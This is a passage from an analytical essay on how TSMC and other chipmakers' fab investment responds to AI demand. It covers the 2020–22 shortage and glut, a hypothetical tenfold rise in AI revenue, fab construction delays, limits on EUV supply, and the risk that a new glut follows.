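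Governments influenced where TSMC built and perhaps how much. The United States awarded the company up to $6.6 billion in grants in 2024 and later threatened tariffs on imported chips. American customers and politicians want fabs in Arizona, but construction costs more there, so the same money would have bought more capacity in Taiwan.

Other problems make the response look weaker than it was. TSMC's 2026 spending depends partly on how many machines its suppliers can deliver, and its tool forecast suggests that it would have bought more if it could. Fab spending also affects AI revenue. Nvidia can only sell chips that TSMC has made, so its sales in 2024 and 2025 depended on fabs that TSMC had paid for several years earlier.

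### The shortage of 2020–22 and the glut that followed

TSMC responded faster and more strongly to the previous boom, which came during the pandemic. People bought laptops and other electronics to work and study at home. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020, and by the time they wanted the chips again, foundries had sold the capacity to other customers. To protect themselves, many customers then ordered more chips than they needed.

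In 2021, TSMC announced a plan to invest $100 billion over three years. Its capex more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, from $17.2 billion to $36.3 billion, while its revenue rose by two-thirds, from $45.5 billion to $75.9 billion. Capex therefore grew about 1.5% for each 1% of growth in its same-year revenue, compared with only about 0.8% from 2023 to 2026.

The boom ended before many of the new fabs opened. Sales of PCs and phones fell in 2022, and customers used up the chips they had stockpiled instead of ordering more. That autumn, TSMC cut its investment budget for the year, originally $40–44 billion, and postponed 7 nm lines planned for Kaohsiung. Its revenue fell by 9% in 2023. It still invested about $97 billion from 2021 to 2023, nearly as much as it had planned.

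Memory makers suffered more because they sell standard products whose prices drop quickly in a glut. The contract price of a common DRAM chip fell by roughly two-thirds between mid-2021 and autumn 2023. SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023 and cut its capital spending by more than half. Micron cut its spending from about $12 billion to $7 billion.

This glut explains much of chipmakers' slow response to AI. Nvidia's sales took off in 2023, when TSMC had idle lines and memory makers were losing money. At first, TSMC could make more AI chips with its existing capacity, since accelerators needed only a small share of its advanced wafers. The spending of 2021 and 2022, which looked excessive in 2023, had paid for some of the 5 nm and 3 nm lines that later made AI chips.

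Across both booms, TSMC's capex grew almost in proportion to its revenue. From 2020 to 2026, capex grew 3.6-fold and revenue 3.9-fold, a response of about 0.95. Capex grew faster than revenue in the first boom and more slowly at the start of the second.

A glut after the current boom would affect different fabs from the 2021 shortage, when carmakers and others ran short of cheap chips made on old nodes. In July 2026, Wei said that capacity on old nodes was scarce only for products such as the power-management chips and sensors used in AI data centres, and that demand for most other chips on those nodes was not strong. The new investment is concentrated in leading-edge logic and HBM, which need the most expensive machines and would have few other large customers if AI spending fell.

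The earlier glut also tested contracts like the ones SK Hynix is signing. During the shortage, the American foundry GlobalFoundries signed long-term agreements with customers, some of whom paid in advance. In 2023, it collected fees from customers that took fewer wafers than they had promised, but it let some delay their purchases. The contracts reduced its losses but didn't keep its fabs full, and SK Hynix's deposits may have the same effect.

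## What would happen to fab construction if AI revenue rose to trillions of dollars?

If AI revenue rose tenfold within two years, AI companies would pay much more for chips but would get few extra ones before about 2030. A chipmaker needs around three years after deciding to build a fab to produce wafers in large volumes, and extra money would shorten only part of that time. By the fifth year, capacity might be about 44% higher than it would otherwise be. Larger increases would not be possible until the makers of EUV machines and their suppliers had expanded too.

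### A tenfold rise in revenue

Suppose AI developers' combined revenue rises from $200 billion a year at the start of 2027 (a round number) to $2 trillion a year at the start of 2029, and suppliers and lenders expect it to stay at that level. The researcher Carl Shulman put the world's wages at $50–70 trillion a year in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. $2 trillion would be 3–4% of that total.

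Developers could earn this much without ten times as many chips. On the central path to 95 gigawatts of new chips in 2030, the world's AI capacity would grow about 2.5-fold over those two years, from roughly 52 gigawatts to 130. Developers would then have to earn four times as much per gigawatt. Better chips, higher prices and a shift of compute from research to paying customers would all help. Revenue could therefore reach this level before any of the fabs it paid for were finished.

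The incentive to build those fabs would be very large. In *Dylan Patel*, a later 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Patel, the host estimated that $6 billion of fabs and tools can supply a gigawatt of AI chips every year. If each gigawatt earned $100 billion a year, the chips made over five years would earn $1.5 trillion in that time, since the first year's chips would earn for five years, the second year's for four, and so on.

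Both of his figures are rough. He got the $6 billion by having a language model run SemiAnalysis's model of fab equipment and then adding the cost of buildings. Dylan Patel's highest figure for Anthropic's revenue was $50 billion a year per gigawatt, half of what the host assumed. In this scenario, the average would be only about $15 billion, because many chips do research or other work that brings in no AI revenue.

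Even at $15 billion a year, a gigawatt would earn $75 billion in five years. That is over $20 billion more than its chips, data centre and electricity would cost, and its share of the $6 billion fab would be $1.2 billion. Dylan Patel agreed that companies would respond to such returns, but he compared the supply chain to a whip, where movement at one end takes a long time to reach the other.

### The first two years: higher prices

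Nearly all the chips that companies install in the first two years will come from fabs already running or under construction. AI developers can spend more on those chips, but most of the extra money will raise prices and move compute from one user to another.

Renting a gigawatt cost about $10–15 billion a year in 2026. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to pay $25–50 billion per gigawatt to get about 70% of the compute coming online in 2028. They would outbid companies that run open-weight models, ordinary cloud customers, and perhaps Google's and Meta's own products. When the host asked why the industry would add only 80 gigawatts that year if compute became so valuable, Patel replied that 80 was already his upper bound.

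Long contracts would keep some of the money from reaching chipmakers. Patel said in March that more than 98% of CoreWeave's compute was on contracts longer than three years, so the company could charge higher prices only for new capacity and the few contracts that expired. A developer that had signed early would keep its cheap compute and most of the extra profit. A chipmaker would therefore see a weaker boom in its orders than the developer saw in its sales.

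Scarce machines would also resell for more. Patel suggested that anyone who could persuade ASML to sell them an EUV machine for $400 million should hold on to it, then resell it for over $1 billion. Such a resale would affect which chipmaker got the machine, but not how many machines exist.

Moving wafers from phones to AI would produce some extra AI chips, but far fewer than it once could have. In 2023, Shulman estimated from a rough check that Nvidia had provided less than 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2021, and he noted that most of Nvidia's chips were not for AI. He thought redirecting existing fabs could raise AI chip output more than tenfold. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew about 13-fold from 2022 to 2025, partly because of higher prices, while TSMC's capex in 2025 was only slightly above its 2022 level.

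By 2026, AI companies had used up much of this slack. If AI takes 86% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2027, taking all the remaining wafers would allow only 16% more AI chips on that node. AI companies could still take 2 nm wafers from phone makers, but only for chips they had already designed for 2 nm. Higher yields and upgrades to EUV machines would increase output slightly.

### What money can speed up

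New fabs become the main source of extra chips from about the third year. The table divides a fab project into stages and shows which delays a rich customer could shorten and which it mostly couldn't. Some of the times come from *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a blog post by an engineer who builds AI systems for one of Samsung's American fabs.

| Stage | What money shortens | What it does not |
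|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Finding land, preparing applications, buying a site with power | Legal deadlines and political opposition |
| Building and cleanroom | Night shifts, overtime, work on several parts at once | Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength |
| Ordering tools | Early orders, deposits, outbidding other chipmakers | The number of EUV machines ASML can build |
| Installing tools | More crews, pipes and cables assembled off site | 7–9 months to assemble an EUV machine and set it up |
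| Qualification and yield | More test wafers, engineers from running fabs | Months for each wafer to pass through the line |
| Staff | Higher pay, more training places | Years of experience in processes such as etching |

Construction time could fall most in the United States, where permits and shorter working hours make a fab take about a year and a half longer to build than in Taiwan. If the government sped up permits and the chipmaker paid for night shifts, they might save more than a year. Taiwan's average of 20 months would be much harder to beat because experienced crews there already work round the clock.

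Chipmakers can also save time by starting each stage before they are sure they will need it. They can order tools when they break ground rather than when the cleanroom is ready, and they can build empty shells in advance, as SK Hynix has begun to do. Higher revenue makes this approach more worthwhile, because an unused building costs little compared with a year of lost sales.

Improving yield is harder to speed up. A chip goes through thousands of process steps, and the Samsung engineer writes that a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. If a wafer takes three months to finish, engineers can see the full result of a change only four times a year. They can inspect wafers partway through, and more money lets them test more changes in each round, but it adds few rounds. Some faults also appear only at high volume, when a line runs a thousand wafers a day.

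Yield learning delays a fab on a new node more than a copy of an existing fab. TSMC's first Arizona fab matched Taiwanese yields early because engineers already knew the process. A chipmaker that wanted more AI chips quickly would therefore do better to copy its 3 nm fabs than to wait for its newest node, even though the chips from each 3 nm wafer would provide less computing power.

After producing its first wafers, a fab takes another one to two years to ramp up to full output. If the first wafers take 20 months, the fab reaches full output about three years after the project starts, or slightly later.

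### How much capacity after five years?

Suppose leading-edge capacity normally grows by 25% a year, about the rate TSMC had planned for 3 nm and 5 nm together. After the rise in revenue, chipmakers decide to add twice as much each year relative to what they already have, but the new orders take three years to produce wafers. Capacity then grows by 50% a year from the end of the third year:

New capacity ÷ old path = (1.50 ÷ 1.25)^(years since the start − 3)

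| Years after the rise | Old path | New path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 3 | 195 | 195 | None |
| 4 | 244 | 293 | 20% |
| 5 | 305 | 439 | 44% |
| 7 | 477 | 989 | 107% |
| 10 | 931 | 3,337 | 258% |

If AI revenue began rising sharply in January 2027, the new orders would add no capacity before January 2030, so they would barely change forecasts for that year. By the end of 2031, the world would have 44% more capacity than under the old plans. If chipmakers only doubled the number of wafers in those plans, and didn't keep raising it as capacity grew, the increase would be 36%.

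The difference after five years depends heavily on the length of the delay. It would be 73% with a two-year delay and 20% with a four-year delay. To be 44% ahead after a four-year delay, chipmakers would have to grow capacity by 80% in the fifth year.

The example also assumes that equipment makers can supply the extra tools. ASML hopes to build about 110 standard EUV machines in 2028, but chipmakers would soon want well over 200 a year if they doubled the capacity they add. The later rows of the table are possible only if ASML and its suppliers grow as quickly as the fabs do.

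### After five years: more machines

ASML's suppliers started to accept larger forecasts during 2026. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel said Carl Zeiss now thought it needed to make enough mirrors for 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade, though it had not thought so earlier in the year. Patel thought the economics justified even higher production.

Patel said that giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand would help, but that somebody would have to do the same for every company in the supply chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 suppliers each make a part nobody else can make, and that each independently has a 95% chance of doubling its output on time. The chance that all 50 succeed is 0.95^50, or about 8%. ASML could reduce the risk of delays by holding larger stocks of parts or redesigning the machine around a late supplier, but paying only for more Zeiss mirrors would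 mostly move the shortage to another part.

He didn't expect anyone to make such payments within the next three years, because the world was short of capital. He expected the AI developers to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, while the whole supply chain invested about $2 trillion. In the scenario here, the developers' revenue would reach $2 trillion by 2029, so a shortage of capital would be much less of an obstacle. Patel expected spending on fab equipment to be around $200 billion in 2027, and a tenth of that $2 trillion would double it.

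The delays would still add up. A mirror maker has to build workshops and train people before it can make more mirrors. ASML then assembles the machines, and a chipmaker installs them and runs wafers through them, which takes more than another year. If the mirror maker's expansion took three years, the first extra chips would appear about five years after the decision.

Costs could fall once the suppliers had expanded. Shulman said that some of ASML's suppliers make small numbers of strange parts that have no other use. If chipmakers wanted 10 or 100 times as many machines, those suppliers could switch to mass production. He thought that cheaper equipment and longer production runs might eventually cut the cost of computing by another factor of ten, after which electricity would limit further savings.

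He was describing a world in which chips had stopped improving. In that case, a fab could make up-to-date chips for decades, and a foundry would take less risk by building one. As long as new nodes arrive every few years, a fab earns most of its profit early in its life.

### The case for a much faster expansion

Shulman argued that sufficiently capable AI would justify untried measures to speed up fab construction. A $40,000 chip that could do the work of a skilled person earning $100 an hour would pay for itself in 17 days of continuous work. He thought a chip running AI as capable as the best engineers might bring in close to $10 million a year. Buyers could then afford to pay ten times as much for fabs that opened sooner.

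Even the less extreme scenario could support that price. If the fabs behind each gigawatt of yearly output cost $60 billion instead of $6 billion, and that cost were spread over five years of output, each gigawatt's share would rise from $1.2 billion to $12 billion. That is still less than the roughly $20 billion left after other costs. Chip designers and memory makers also have large profits that they currently return to shareholders.

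Shulman explained that a company expecting to use a factory for ten years can spread its cost over ten years of output. But if the aim is to double all of industry within a year, that year's output has to justify most of the cost, so capital costs about ten times as much per unit. He thought cheaper labour, larger production runs and better designs could offset this.

He cited as a precedent American industry in the Second World War, which greatly increased military production within several years by converting civilian factories. But there is no comparable civilian industry to convert to making EUV optics. Even wartime factories took time to reach full speed. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941 and was making about one bomber an hour in 1944. A fab now takes roughly the same three years.

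AI could also do some of the work of building fabs. Shulman imagined AI systems guiding inexperienced workers through headsets or phones, which would help fab builders who can't find enough trained technicians. He noted that the car industry makes over 60 million cars a year, and estimated that if it made the same mass of robots instead, it would make a billion of them. Those robots could build more factories. He thought the number of robots might eventually double within months, but this would require far more capable AI than a company needs to earn $2 trillion.

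Physical limits on Earth would leave room for decades of growth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. It starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which it puts at 0.1–0.3%, and supposes that the share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could then increase the energy that the economy captures about 3,000-fold:

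100 × 3,000 = 300,000

AI has already used some of this room. If 52 gigawatts of AI capacity ran continuously, it would use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, so AI's share could rise only about 7- to 20-fold before reaching the note's ceiling of 10–30%. That still leaves room for more than four orders of magnitude of growth. The estimate is useful for ruling out an early physical ceiling, but it doesn't show how soon production could grow that much. Growing 300,000-fold would take 18 years if production doubled every year and 57 years if it grew 25% a year.

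### Could AI itself speed up chipmaking?

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that even very capable AI would do little to speed up chip production at first. The Samsung engineer imagines AI that does all computer-based office work at ten times human speed, and estimates that over the next two or three years it would raise growth in capacity at 7 nm and newer from 14% a year to 16.8–18.2%. After three years, the world would have only 8–11% more of this capacity than otherwise.

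The engineer expects AI to plan construction, find the causes of defects and train technicians. Better planning might cut three to six months from the 18–38 months that construction takes. But AI couldn't make concrete set faster, nobody could tell how a wafer turned out until the line had finished it, and ASML would still depend on specialised suppliers.

The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do almost everything in a modern fab except maintenance and repairs. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them with expensive tools.

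The engineer has direct experience of these problems and is 70–80% confident in the analysis of the bottlenecks. The growth estimate is much less certain and is described in the post as a guess. The estimate also covers only the period when almost nobody expects new fabs to contribute much, so someone can accept an 8–11% gain after three years and still expect a very large one after ten.

Many of the physical delays would postpone the first extra chips without limiting how many could follow. Concrete may need a month to harden, but builders can pour it at 20 sites in the same month. A wafer may spend three months in the fab, but a larger fab can process more wafers at once. The eventual size of the expansion would be limited, though, if every site needed the same scarce machine or the same few experts.

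The argument about robots also mainly covers work inside finished fabs. Robots or AI-guided workers might help more by building fabs and making parts for chipmaking machines. The engineer lists construction labour as one limit but doesn't consider what would happen if robots raised the output of ASML's suppliers over many years.

ASML's output is the hardest part of the argument to answer. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to over 200 within two years. ASML plans to reach about 110 a year in that time, without the revenue or AI in these scenarios. This growth from ordinary demand is faster than the post's baseline suggests, but well short of a threefold increase. Negele and colleagues also expect a shortage of skilled people to slow chipmaking over the next decade.

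Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 46% chance that the world could build enough chips and power plants for AI to do nearly all human work by 2043, assuming that the necessary software and robots existed. They expected manufacturing to be easy if AI needed around 100,000 wafers but nearly impossible if it needed a billion, especially if investors doubted the returns.

At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt of AI compute, 100,000 wafers would be enough for less than two gigawatts. A billion wafers would be enough for about 18,000 gigawatts, which would use around five times as much electricity as the world generates. Trillions of dollars in steady revenue would remove much of the doubt about returns, but the chips would still need new power plants.

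### How growth models treat fabs

Economic models of AI growth include investment in hardware, but they simplify the steps that make fabs slow. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how quickly AI might progress from being able to automate 20% of human cognitive work to all of it. He multiplied three quantities to measure the largest training run:

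Effective compute = quality of software × computing per dollar × dollars spent

In Davidson's model, investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it could readily automate about 6% of tasks, weighted by economic value. Worldwide spending on computing then doubles about every three years, not counting any further boost from faster economic growth. He based this rate on recent chip sales, the time it takes to build a fab, and the growth of munitions production in wartime.

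Davidson's estimate of a doubling every three years means 26% growth a year, almost the same as the old path in the capacity example, so his model has no three-year wait followed by a surge. Actual spending has grown much faster. The four largest cloud companies' capex is on course to rise about 2.6-fold between 2024 and 2026. TSMC's capacity at 3 nm and 5 nm has grown at a rate closer to Davidson's, so his estimate looks more accurate for wafer capacity than for spending.

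Davidson also modelled research into better chips. In his model, spending on hardware research grows by 17% a year after the wake-up. Each time cumulative spending doubles, computing per dollar doubles about five times. But cumulative spending grows by only about 5% a year at first, and its growth rate takes roughly eight years to pass 10%.

A separate one-year delay covers the time between research and new chips. It is an average across improvements that need new fabs and those that don't. If equipment makers also needed new factories, the delay would be longer, and better software would matter relatively more.

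Davidson acknowledges in a footnote to his full *Takeoff speeds report* that demand could push up chip prices once AI added trillions of dollars to the economy. He had not analysed the size of this effect, but said it would depend on how fast chip production could grow. If demand did push up prices, the supply of chips would limit how many AI systems people could run.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links AI investment to the whole economy, much as some climate models link emissions to economic growth. Investment funds research and the chips, fabs and data centres that provide compute. AI uses the compute to automate tasks, which raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for further investment. Similarly, in the scenario here, AI revenue pays for fabs that later allow more revenue.

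*GATE* includes limits on how quickly companies can scale up, but it treats chips, fabs and data centres as one kind of capital. A data centre can take eight months to build and a fab three years or more, so a model that used an average delay would miss a situation like 2026, when buildings were ready before the chips. Epoch AI has argued separately that lead times grow as projects get larger, which would slow investment even in a boom.

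### If revenue falls after chipmakers order the fabs

Fabs take so long to build that they can't help early in a boom and may open after it has ended. AI revenue might fall because customers find the products less useful than they hoped, or because a competitor offers something similar for much less. Revenue could also stall if AI developers hold back their best models. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel said they were doing so because of safety concerns and regulation, which let rivals catch up and could reduce what the developers earned per gigawatt.

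Shulman described another way growth could stop. AI companies can rapidly take chips, money and researchers from other uses, but only once. If this doesn't produce AI that can do most human work, further growth will depend on the slow growth of the population and economy. Fabs that companies ordered during the rush would then open to far slower demand growth than the companies had expected.

Confidence that AI companies can pay for compute can fall and recover in much less time than TSMC needs to build and equip a fab. Patel said that in the second half of 2025, investors doubted whether OpenAI could pay for all the compute it had ordered. Oracle's and CoreWeave's shares fell sharply, and for about four months suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI. They were willing to sign again after OpenAI raised more money.

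The loss from cancelling a fab depends on how far construction has got. Suppose a fab costs $25 billion and its building makes up a third of that (an invented share). A chipmaker that stopped before the tools arrived would have spent about $8 billion, plus any deposits it couldn't recover. If it had already installed the tools, it would have spent nearly the full $25 billion. It might move some machines to another fab or resell them, but resale prices would be low if other chipmakers were cancelling too.

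In the capacity example, if demand for wafers returned to the old path at the end of the fifth year, fabs would be 69% full. If chipmakers then stopped building and demand kept growing by 25% a year, the empty lines would fill in about 20 months. If demand had instead stayed at its third-year level, less than half the capacity would be in use. TSMC's chief executive had this kind of loss in mind when he said that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure", as Stratechery reported.

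Equipment makers would suffer more than chipmakers. Owners of fabs running at 69% of capacity would still sell chips, but they would have no reason to buy machines to expand. Suppliers that had just doubled their workforce could lose most of their orders for new machines and be left with only upgrades and repairs.

A glut would make computing cheap for AI developers. The finished fabs could still make chips, as the lines TSMC paid for during the 2021–22 boom later made AI chips. Companies with enough money could train larger models or offer services that had been too expensive before, which would slowly restore demand.

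Chipmakers might then be too cautious to prepare for the recovery, as memory makers were after their losses in 2023. If a much larger glut began in 2032, AI companies could face another shortage in the second half of the 2030s.
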